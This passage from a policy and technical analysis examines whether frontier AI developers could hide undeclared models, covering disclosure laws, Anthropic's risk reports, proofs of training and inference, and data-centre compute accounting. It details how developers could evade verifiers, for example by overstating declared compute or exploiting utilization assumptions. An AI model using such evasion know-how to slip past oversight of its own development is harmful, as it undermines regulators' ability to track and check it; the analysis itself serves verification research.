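None of these rules requires a list of all internal models. SB 53 comes close, but it requires a summary only of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a developer has nothing to summarize for a model it never assessed. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers, but no official is responsible for looking for models that a developer left out. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

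The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on distillation. It also covered models distilled from a large model if the computing used to train them cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor that December brought the Act closer to California's law and created the new oversight office, whose staff could in time learn enough about each company to notice a gap in its disclosures.

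The EU's two-week notice comes closest to a duty to declare a training run, because it can apply before the run ends. Its threshold is also a tenth of California's, and the Act counts computing used for generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. However, the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company with a large model it never intends to sell could argue for either reading. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and, since August 2026, seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it can only evaluate models it knows about.

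The United States briefly had a broader rule. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department any model they had trained or planned to train with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they meant to release it. Companies also had to report the locations and size of large computing clusters. The department would then have had both a list of training runs and a list of chips to compare it with. It proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the regulation, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

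### The gap in the June 2026 order

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. If a developer never plans to release a model, there is no release date from which to count back the 30 days. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole."

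The order's wording leaves the size of the gap somewhat unclear. The framework must also let developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" are covered, which could include internal ones. The America First Policy Institute acknowledges that it is unclear whether this involves any access or testing, and at what stage. The framework itself might settle the matter, but although the government finalized it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had not published it by 10 September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the things that outsiders did not know.

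The institute's stronger example is the export controls of 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign staff, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The reported text of the department's letter listed both models by name. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month, and the controls did not apply to it. A rule that names particular models does not cover the next one the company trains. The institute also points to Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, so the government knows nothing about its work.

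It proposes three remedies:

- The agencies could read "under development" to mean that companies should offer access to a model as soon as it matches or beats the best one otherwise available inside the company. This would remain voluntary.
- The President could require leading companies to submit such models to the government. That would need some other legal basis, since the order builds a voluntary framework and authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance.
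- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of their best undisclosed models, how much computing they devote to using them, and any weaknesses in their security.

The first two remedies share a trigger that is circular as a check on completeness, because a verifier can't tell whether a model matches the best one inside the company without knowing what else is there. A developer that concealed its best model could also conceal how far the others fell short of it. The trigger would catch an honest developer that had read the order narrowly, which may be all the institute wants. Regular reports would help more with concealment, because they would include a computing figure that someone could compare with the chips.

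### A developer that sets its own scope

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers unreleased models in more detail than any of these rules clearly requires in a public document. Of its two internal models, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Model 2 is somewhat more capable. Mowshowitz, initially sceptical of such reports, concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot it did not have to.

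Anthropic decides which models belong in the report under a policy it wrote. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July covers all publicly deployed models, but it covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

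A comparison with earlier reports makes sense in a risk report, since a second model with the same risks may add little to the analysis. But it means the report can't serve as a complete list of models. Now that Model 2 has appeared, Anthropic could train a Model 3 and a Model 4 with similar abilities and leave both out without violating its policy. This is likely to happen often, since the company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions. Its earlier risk report, from February, listed all Claude models by release date in an appendix, which left no obvious place for unreleased models.

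The reports can also miss recent models. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic says that it doesn't guarantee completeness about anything later. The August report came out on the 14th and covered models as of 15 July. A model that staff began using on 16 July might not appear until the next report, which could come as late as February 2027, six months after the last. The policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that it has an internal model with significantly greater risks, but it sets no deadline for making that determination.

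Undefined terms in Anthropic's policy have already led to a dispute over whether the company complied with it. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, and published its analysis of the model's risks six weeks later, on 7 April. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* examines whether the company missed the 30-day limit. It concludes that nobody can tell, because the policy did not say when the determination had to happen or what made a risk "significant." The post considers it more likely that Anthropic broke a different rule, which required an immediate discussion when it publicly deployed a much more capable model, because some outside companies had been using Mythos for weeks before April. But the policy didn't define public deployment either.

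Anthropic has since changed the wording. Anthropic's (2026) version history shows updates in April and May, one of which refined the rules on these separate analyses, followed by the July version. There have been five versions in less than five months. Anyone checking a report for omissions therefore has to find out which version applied on which day, though frequent revision is reasonable for a company that is learning how to do this. The policy requires an outside review only when a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public report has significant redactions, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

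### Proposals for disclosing internal use

Two recent proposals would make reports like this one more uniform. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single risk report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU code. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and could generally limit the report to the most capable or highest-risk model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, instead considers particular pieces of information about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and weighs the benefit of disclosing each against the risk.

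Both would tell regulators much more about the models they hear of, but neither is designed to produce an inventory. Maheshwari and colleagues deliberately focus on the riskiest model, which saves effort but tells a reader little about the rest. Both also cover only models that a developer has *deployed* internally. This excludes a trained model sitting in storage, though staff could start using it, or a thief could copy it, the next day.

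### The training runs that matter are getting smaller

Better training methods can make a computing threshold obsolete within a few years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. Anthropic's policy uses a factor of three a year as an illustration.

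If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 25 months. Anthropic's illustration also allows for AI systems that double the pace of research. Efficiency would then improve ninefold a year and the same drop would take less than 13 months, so a legislature that reviewed its threshold every two years would always be behind.

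Training runs that start from an existing model can be smaller still. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, and about 147,000, roughly a twentieth as many, to turn V3's base model into R1, which reasons through problems step by step and is far better at mathematics. Distillation can take even less. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics.

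These figures come from 2025, and leading developers now have reasons to put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so their most important post-training runs may be large and easy to notice. But the runs that let somebody catch up have become small, and a verifier who monitors chips will not find one that takes seven chip-hours.

C(m) solves part of this problem, because the total for a small run on a large declared model includes the large model's computing, which puts the run on the list. But it fails when the starting model is one that anyone can download, as in the work of Muennighoff and colleagues, because the second principle of Casper and colleagues leaves such models out of the count. A developer could therefore add a little secret training to the best open model and stay below any plausible threshold. Casper and colleagues recognize that modest further training can substantially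 change a capable model, and they mention a failed 2024 California bill that set a separate threshold for it. They make no recommendation of their own on such cases.

### Computing or capability?

One response is to define the list by what models can do, as the June 2026 order does for cyber abilities, rather than by how much computing power their training used. A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, and it doesn't need lowering each time training becomes more efficient.

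A capability threshold is much harder to check than a computing threshold. A developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it, but learns what the model can do only by training and testing it. A verifier who finds five million unexplained chip-hours can tell at once whether they exceed a computing threshold, but would need the missing model to tell whether it would have passed the government's cyber test. A capability threshold also gives a developer a reason to delay testing, because a model doesn't count as crossing the threshold until someone tests it.

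The tests are becoming less informative. According to Axios, Anthropic said in its August report that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture improvements in its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the company's autonomy tests had already stopped being informative by the February report, for which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Different tests can also give conflicting results. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. Whether Model 2 counts as new enough to list could therefore depend on which test is used.

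The amount of computing used is therefore the better basis for deciding what goes on the list, and capability is the better basis for deciding how much a developer has to say about each entry. An ordinary run could need only a single line with its dates, its chip-hours and the models it started from or learned from. A model with dangerous abilities would need a full risk report, and would go on the list however little computing it took. Listing dangerous models from small runs would depend on developers being honest about their tests, but no rule based on computing could cover those runs anyway.

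Some may object that a list this broad would take too much work. Casper and colleagues warn that it may be impractical to put many similar models through the same requirements. That is a good argument against requiring thousands of risk reports, but a weaker one against requiring thousands of one-line entries, which software could write when each job starts. Anthropic's policy already includes a plan to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development activities and to use AI systems to search them for problems. A small developer without this kind of logging would find the list harder to produce, which is a reason not to set the threshold too low.

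Secrecy is the more serious objection. A list of runs with their sizes and dates would show competitors what a company is working on and how well it is going. Anthropic's policy forbids outside reviewers from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size, and a useful entry would contain something close to two of those. The America First Policy Institute worries about foreign spies inside AI companies, and such a spy could use a central list of the best secret models to choose what to steal. Filing the list confidentially would keep it from competitors if the regulator can keep a secret, but that is not enough between rival states. A developer could instead file a hash of each entry on the day a run starts, and reveal the entry only if an inspector picks it. The number of entries would still be visible, but not their contents, and the developer could not rewrite them later.

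A very low threshold would also make deliberate omissions harder to recognize. Suppose a company runs 5,000 experiments a year that all belong on the list, and forgets to list 1% of them. About 50 runs would then be missing by accident, so if an inspector found a run that the company had deliberately left out, the company could plausibly claim that it had forgotten that one too. If only a dozen runs a year exceeded the threshold, that claim would be hard to believe.

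## What does a proof of training show?

A proof of training is evidence that a given model came from a declared training process. It lets a verifier check that the run took place as described and used roughly as much computing as the developer claims. The check on computing matters because a developer can overstate the chip-hours of the runs it declares to hide another run.

The verifier can repeat parts of the training and compare the results, which is practical today but doesn't firmly guarantee against forgery. Alternatively, the developer can produce a cryptographic proof, which offers that guarantee without the verifier having to repeat any training, but producing one for a large run still takes too much computation.

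### Re-running parts of a training run

The method of re-running comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They designed it to settle who trained a stolen model, and to catch faulty or dishonest computers when a developer spreads training over machines it doesn't control. The developer trains as usual but keeps a log, which contains:

- a snapshot of the weights every *k* steps, where one step processes one batch of data and adjusts the weights once
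- a record of which data went into each step, with a hash of that data
- the settings at each step, such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move

The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a time stamp. It can keep the data to itself until the verifier asks for a particular batch, because the hash prevents it from substituting other data later. The verifier then works through four steps:

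1. Check the starting weights. Developers usually start a new model from random numbers with a known distribution, and a statistical test shows whether the logged weights fit it. If the run started from an existing model, the verifier asks for a proof of that model too.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring snapshots, and choose the segments with the largest moves.
3. Load the snapshot at the start of each chosen segment and repeat the *k* steps with the logged data and settings.
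4. Accept the segment if the distance between the resulting weights and the next logged snapshot is at most a tolerance, δ.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes because honest training usually updates the weights gradually, while a forger who saved effort would probably leave a large jump in them somewhere.

Suppose a run on 10,000 chips takes 90 days and a million steps, so each step uses 21.6 chip-hours. With a snapshot every 1,000 steps, storing the snapshots of a model with a trillion weights takes about two petabytes, and repeating ten segments takes 216,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the run. A snapshot every 100 steps would reduce the repeated work to 0.1% of the run but take 20 petabytes. Actual storage would be several times higher, because the snapshots must also include the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which the verifier needs to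 resume training.

Checking a few segments can expose a large overstatement. If a developer used 15 million chip-hours and reported 25 million, it would have to invent 40% of the log. A verifier who chose ten segments at random would then pick at least one invented segment with probability 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. But the check works only if invented segments fail when the verifier repeats them.

### Why the results never match exactly

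Chips round the result of every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but they add up enormous quantities of numbers, in an order that varies with the software, the type of chip and how much other work the machine is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave one model the same input 1,000 times. The software always chose the most likely next token, so the replies should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so an early difference carries into every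 later step and may grow.

The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, and Jia and colleagues recommend setting δ separately for each combination of model, data, settings and hardware. One value they suggest is the average size of a few weight updates. If δ is too small, honest developers fail the check, but if it is too large, a developer can alter some of the training and still pass.

Developers could instead force their chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which would allow a tolerance of zero. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. Fixing the order is much harder for the largest models, because developers often split a single layer across several chips. The existing settings that guarantee a fixed order then reduce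 the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this loss.

### Checking which data produced the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses more on the data. It uses the term "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. Such a proof would also help establish how much computing the run took. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token of training text, so a model with a trillion weights takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train on five trillion tokens.

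One of their tools is to require the developer to commit to a random seed before training. The seed is a single number that software uses to generate the random numbers that set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Once committed, the developer can't search afterwards for initial weights or a data order that makes a false log look right.

Another tool uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to its training data, predicting a piece of text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier can compare the snapshots from before and after a segment. If the model's predictions improved no more on the data logged for that segment than on similar data from elsewhere, the model probably didn't train on the logged data at that point. This check takes little compute, because the verifier only has to run the model.

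The test is less useful for finding data that the developer left out of the log, because the verifier has to know which text to try. Shen and colleagues describe the same obstacle for public summaries of training data. Re-running a segment can help reveal secretly added data, because the verifier will get different weights without it. However, the effect of a small addition may fall within the tolerance.

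### How hard is it to fake a log?

To forge a training log, someone who had only the finished weights would have to invent a history that leads to them. Jia and colleagues show that working backwards through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes at least as much computing as training did. This rules out that method of forgery, but not all others.

Published attacks have since broken some of the security claims made for proof-of-learning. Choi and colleagues report that their own checks catch a wide variety of attacks in experiments, including all known attacks from the proof-of-learning literature at the time. This is good evidence that the checks catch known attacks, but it doesn't prove that they would catch a new one.

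A verifier looking for missing models mainly needs to know whether a developer can forge a training log with less computing than the training it describes. If so, the developer could declare an imaginary run of 10 million chip-hours and use the hours saved for a secret one. A forgery that takes as much computing as real training would not help hide a secret run, because it would leave no chip-hours for one.

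Re-running segments of the training also requires the weights, the data and the training code, which a developer won't give to a rival state. The two sides could re-run the segments inside a secure enclave if both trusted the hardware, though a segment of a very large run would need a cluster of enclaves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights and data secret without relying on trusted hardware. The developer publishes hashes of its starting weights, its dataset and its final weights, and then proves this statement:

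*There exist starting weights, a dataset and final weights that match these hashes, and the declared training procedure turns the starting weights into the final weights using that dataset.*

A cryptographic proof of training covers every step of the run and needs no error tolerance. A developer could forge one only by breaking the underlying cryptography.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proving training substantially harder than proving inference. The proof has to cover the weight updates at every step as well as the arithmetic of running the model. Early systems could handle only very simple statistical models. Kaizen (2024) chains its proofs so that the final one stays the same size however long the training lasts. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zkDL, a faster system that uses graphics chips to prove individual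 steps.

For language models, researchers have narrowed what has to be proved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and a system called VeriLoRA both prove fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove the performance of a finished checkpoint instead of the training steps, which they consider too computationally demanding to prove. The developer commits to the checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it.

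| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training | About 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkDL | Full training, one step at a time | 10 million weights | Under a second per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of small added matrices | A language model, with 2,048 tokens per step | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
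| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning of small added matrices | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished checkpoint | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

The proofs are small. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof of one step is 220 kilobytes. A final proof that covers the whole run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

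zkLLMPoT is the most practical of these systems for a large model, because its cost doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For the same reason, it can't show how much computing the developer used. A verifier who wants to account for chip-hours would learn no more from it than from any other audit of a submitted model.

These systems are far from able to prove the largest training runs. At VeriLoRA's speed, one chip could prove 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in about 29 days, which is feasible, especially since many chips could share the work. But a full training run changes every weight, in a model that may be a hundred times larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a run with existing methods would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take around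 123,000 years.

The existing proof systems also need exact whole numbers, so they prove a converted version of the training rather than the rounded calculations that the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design to avoid both problems. The developer commits to the dataset, the model's design and the starting weights. During training, the chips publish hashes of their intermediate results, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps to challenge. The developer repeats each of these steps and proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct and matches the hashes.

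The design includes taps because, without an outside witness, a developer could publish consistent hashes for "phantom computations" that never happened. Because the developer proves only a sample, the extra work during training would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible by about mid-2029, but they list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. These are large omissions because leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models.

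### Checking inference as well

Even a proof of every declared training run would leave much of a data centre's work unexplained, because its chips are also used heavily to answer users and run agents. A developer could record a secret training run as inference, so a verifier has to check that the declared inference took place. This check is even more important for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training examples by inference during the run.

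Some proposals would check only inference. Under a pause on training, a verifier would try to establish that the monitored chips ran only permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this approach and notes that inference checks need other measures to account for undeclared computation. Checking training is arguably harder, but it would let an agreement permit some training.

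Karvonen and colleagues check inference by repeating it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the model would have picked at each position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the reply, because the chips can process all the tokens at once.

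More than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, let *t* be the token in the reply and *v* the verifier's choice. The method measures

(score of *v* + noise for *v*) − (score of *t* + noise for *t*).

The difference is zero if the tokens match, and small if rounding changed which of two close candidates was chosen. A different model or seed produces larger differences. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Subtler changes are harder to detect when the provider and verifier use different chips, because honest results then vary more.

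Repeating inference requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a company that keeps its weights secret never have all of these. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for them, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

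Nine months later, Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that such proofs could help to verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.8 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds.

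Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. No company would do that for every reply, but the developer could commit to a log of all its replies, and the verifier could then demand proofs for one in every thousand. That would add 7% to 9% to the chip time, and a busy data centre would still provide thousands of samples. A proof of training with the same overhead would need sampling too, because proving all of a 90-day run would keep the same chips busy for almost 18 years.

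FlashProve also has gaps. According to Solberg, by default it checks only one token in each window of 1,024, and it doesn't check the random choice of tokens. Its proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, whose top-ranked token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Unless a developer ran the whole-number version for its staff and customers, the proofs would cover a slightly different model from the one they use. Anthropic has formally proved that the protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the protocol exactly matches the software people run.

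Song's system keeps the ordinary arithmetic and proves randomly chosen parts of each reply. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering this share to 10% takes 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proofs. The default may be good enough for customers, since a provider that switches to a cheaper model usually changes nearly all of the computation, but it would be far too loose for finding secret training. Even with a 10% tolerance, a developer that declared 20 million chip-hours of inference could in principle divert almost 2 million of them, or about 13 times what DeepSeek reported using to turn V3's base model into R1.

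### From single proofs to the whole list

Like an audit, a proof of training covers only the model that the developer submits. If staff copied model A's weights on day 60 of its training to make a secret model, D, A's training log would be the same as if they hadn't.

The one exception is an undeclared model that a declared model was built on, because each run has to start from random weights or from a model with its own proof. If the developer had built A on an undeclared model E, A's starting weights would fail the test for randomness, and the developer would have to produce a proof for E. A full set of valid proofs can therefore show that no declared model started from an undeclared one. The proofs can't rule out undeclared models that, like D, started from a declared one, or that have no connection with any declared model. They also wouldn't reveal E if the developer had used it only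 to write A's training data, because the log identifies the data but not necessarily who or what produced it.

A developer might also try to use one proof twice. Song notes that a proof of inference shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation but not which chips did it, and the same is true of a training log. A developer could therefore claim the same run for two data centres, or present last year's run as this year's. Verifiers can prevent much of this by keeping all the proofs in one register and contributing a fresh random number to the seed on the day a run begins. The developer could not have started the run before receiving that number, and the run must have ended by the time stamped on the final hash.

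Proofs of training are evidence that a developer's disclosure is complete only if a verifier adds up the computing they cover and compares the total with an independent measurement of everything the chips did. If the chips did 50 million chip-hours and the proofs account for 47 million, a missing run on those chips used at most 3 million, give or take the measurement error. Each further proof lowers that limit. Understating a run only increases the computing the developer has left to explain, so the verifier most needs a proof to show that the developer has not overstated the computing a run used.

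## Can all the computing in a known data centre be accounted for?

Compute accounting applies this subtraction to a whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

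A verifier can measure from outside how long the chips were active, but declared work is a number of operations. To compare the two, the verifier has to convert operations into chip-hours, which requires knowing the chips' utilization. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software, and that there is no simple way to deduce it from outside.

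### One data centre for 90 days

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and all of them are active for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. That makes

100,000 × 2,160 = 2.16 × 10^8 chip-hours.

The developer declares work that took 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier confirms the figure by re-running samples. A chip does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at peak speed. At 40% utilization it does 1.44 × 10^18, so the declared work would account for all 216 million chip-hours.

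But if the developer really reached 50% utilization, the declared work took only 172.8 million chip-hours. The other 43.2 million, a fifth of the total, would have been enough for a secret run of about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilization. The developer could have used 20,000 chips for the full 90 days, or every chip for 18 days, without creating a discrepancy in the account.

A cautious verifier might therefore assume 50%. An honest developer that reached only 40% could then explain just 172.8 million chip-hours, and a fifth of its computing would appear to be missing. In general, let *a* be the utilization that the verifier assumes and *r* the one that the developer reached:

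- If *r* is higher than *a*, the developer can hide a share 1 − *a*/*r* of its chip-hours.
- If *r* is lower than *a*, a share 1 − *r*/*a* looks missing although the developer hid nothing.

The 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the example is a little below California's threshold of 10^26 and almost eight times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The 43.2 million chip-hours are about 15 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

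Nuclear inspectors work with much smaller errors. At the 1% standard error that the IAEA uses for plutonium plants, a verifier could expect to notice a secret run only if it took at least 3.3% of the total, or about 7.1 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization that is about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold, so the verifier could only just detect a run at that threshold and would probably miss one the size of V3's.

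### Three ways to balance the account

The example uses the simplest of three methods that Baker and colleagues propose, which they call option A:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

The verifier compares the result with the number of active chip-hours, which electricity meters on the servers' power supplies can count. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high utilization, so that a developer gains nothing by being more efficient than expected, though this assumption leads to more false alarms.

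Option B compares operations with operations, and it depends on a distinction between two kinds of utilization. After running the model forwards on some data, a chip works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each weight. This backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model needs, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts the repeated ones. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A developer that repeats the whole forward pass does eight, so if its MFU is 40%, its HFU is 53%.

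The verifier estimates how many operations the hardware performed, and compares this with

hardware operations explained = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU).

In the example, a developer that repeated every forward pass would have performed 4.15 × 10^26 hardware operations for its 3.11 × 10^26 declared ones. A verifier who allowed a ratio of 4/3 between hardware and declared operations would find nothing missing. But a developer with enough memory to avoid the repeats could do the declared work with 3.11 × 10^26 operations and put the other 1.04 × 10^26 into a secret run just above California's threshold. If the verifier allowed no repeats at all, an honest developer that had repeated every pass could not account for a quarter of its operations.

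Baker and colleagues suggest forbidding developers from exceeding the assumed ratio. A ratio of one would remove the ambiguity but make training considerably less efficient. Option B suits inference better, because inference has no backward pass and the two kinds of utilization are normally equal.

It also needs an estimate of the hardware operations, which the verifier could get from the chips' electricity use:

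operations between times *s* and *t* = the integral of *P* × *e* from *s* to *t*,

where *P* is the power that the chips draw and *e* is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. Power is easy to measure, but *e* changes with the number format, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the clock speed and the cooling.

A verifier may therefore learn only that a chip did one of several possible amounts of work. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. In a given period, the first could do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could do 200 of A or 100 of B. If each server does the job it is faster at, the developer performs 400 operations. The developer could then claim that each server did the job it is slower at, which would account for only 200. To prevent this, the verifier could insist that developers assign jobs to the servers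 that do them efficiently, which they have good reason to do anyway.

Under option C, the verifier works out what pattern of power use or data traffic each declared job should produce over time, for example by running the job on similar chips in a data centre that both sides trust. Then

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose measured pattern matches a verified job.

This avoids having to choose a single figure for utilization. Early experiments are encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained prohibited training, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected most training runs in simulated power readings for a whole facility. But both studies set out to distinguish training from permitted work, and a secret training run with the same design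 as a declared one would probably look much like it. Baker and colleagues also worry that a developer might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, which would free the remaining hours.

### Inflating the declared work

All three options depend on the declared work being real. Baker and colleagues describe three ways a developer could exaggerate that work. The developer could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code full of pointless calculations that it never performed, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with a much smaller model.

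A verifier can look for duplicate jobs and ask the developer to reproduce a model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Pointless calculations are harder to find, because someone has to go through the code and decide whether each part does anything useful. It would help to check whether the model performs as well as it should after the training the developer claims, but performance is too loosely related to computing for this to expose a small exaggeration.

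A developer could also submit slow code and run a faster version in secret. Re-running the slow code would give the right results, so the verifier would learn that the job was real but not how long the developer took to run it. This is one reason to assume an efficient developer in option A.

### What utilization do developers reach?

No chip spends all its time on useful operations. Some time goes to waiting for data from memory or for other chips, and some to steps that the usual measures of utilization leave out. These measures generally count only matrix multiplications, the operations on large tables of numbers that make up most of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA (2026) cites a study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplications accounted for 99.8% of the operations in training but only 61% of the running time.

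Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about 50%, but the best recent measurements, from research by the chipmaker Nvidia, are much lower. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training on a group of large internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks; they consider 35–50% healthy. A later and larger set of measurements, covering 54.8 million chip-hours, averaged 17.2% for general language-model training. Nvidia adds that its best-tuned runs reached 30–40%, and that inference and reinforcement learning can be expected to score lower.

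A company with one very expensive run has more reason to tune it than a research division with hundreds of users, so these averages may not apply to the leading developers' main runs. But where they do apply, they would cause serious false alarms. If a verifier assumed 50% and an honest developer reached 20%, about 130 million chip-hours, or 60% of the total in the example, would appear to be missing. That is three times as many as the developer in the example could hide.

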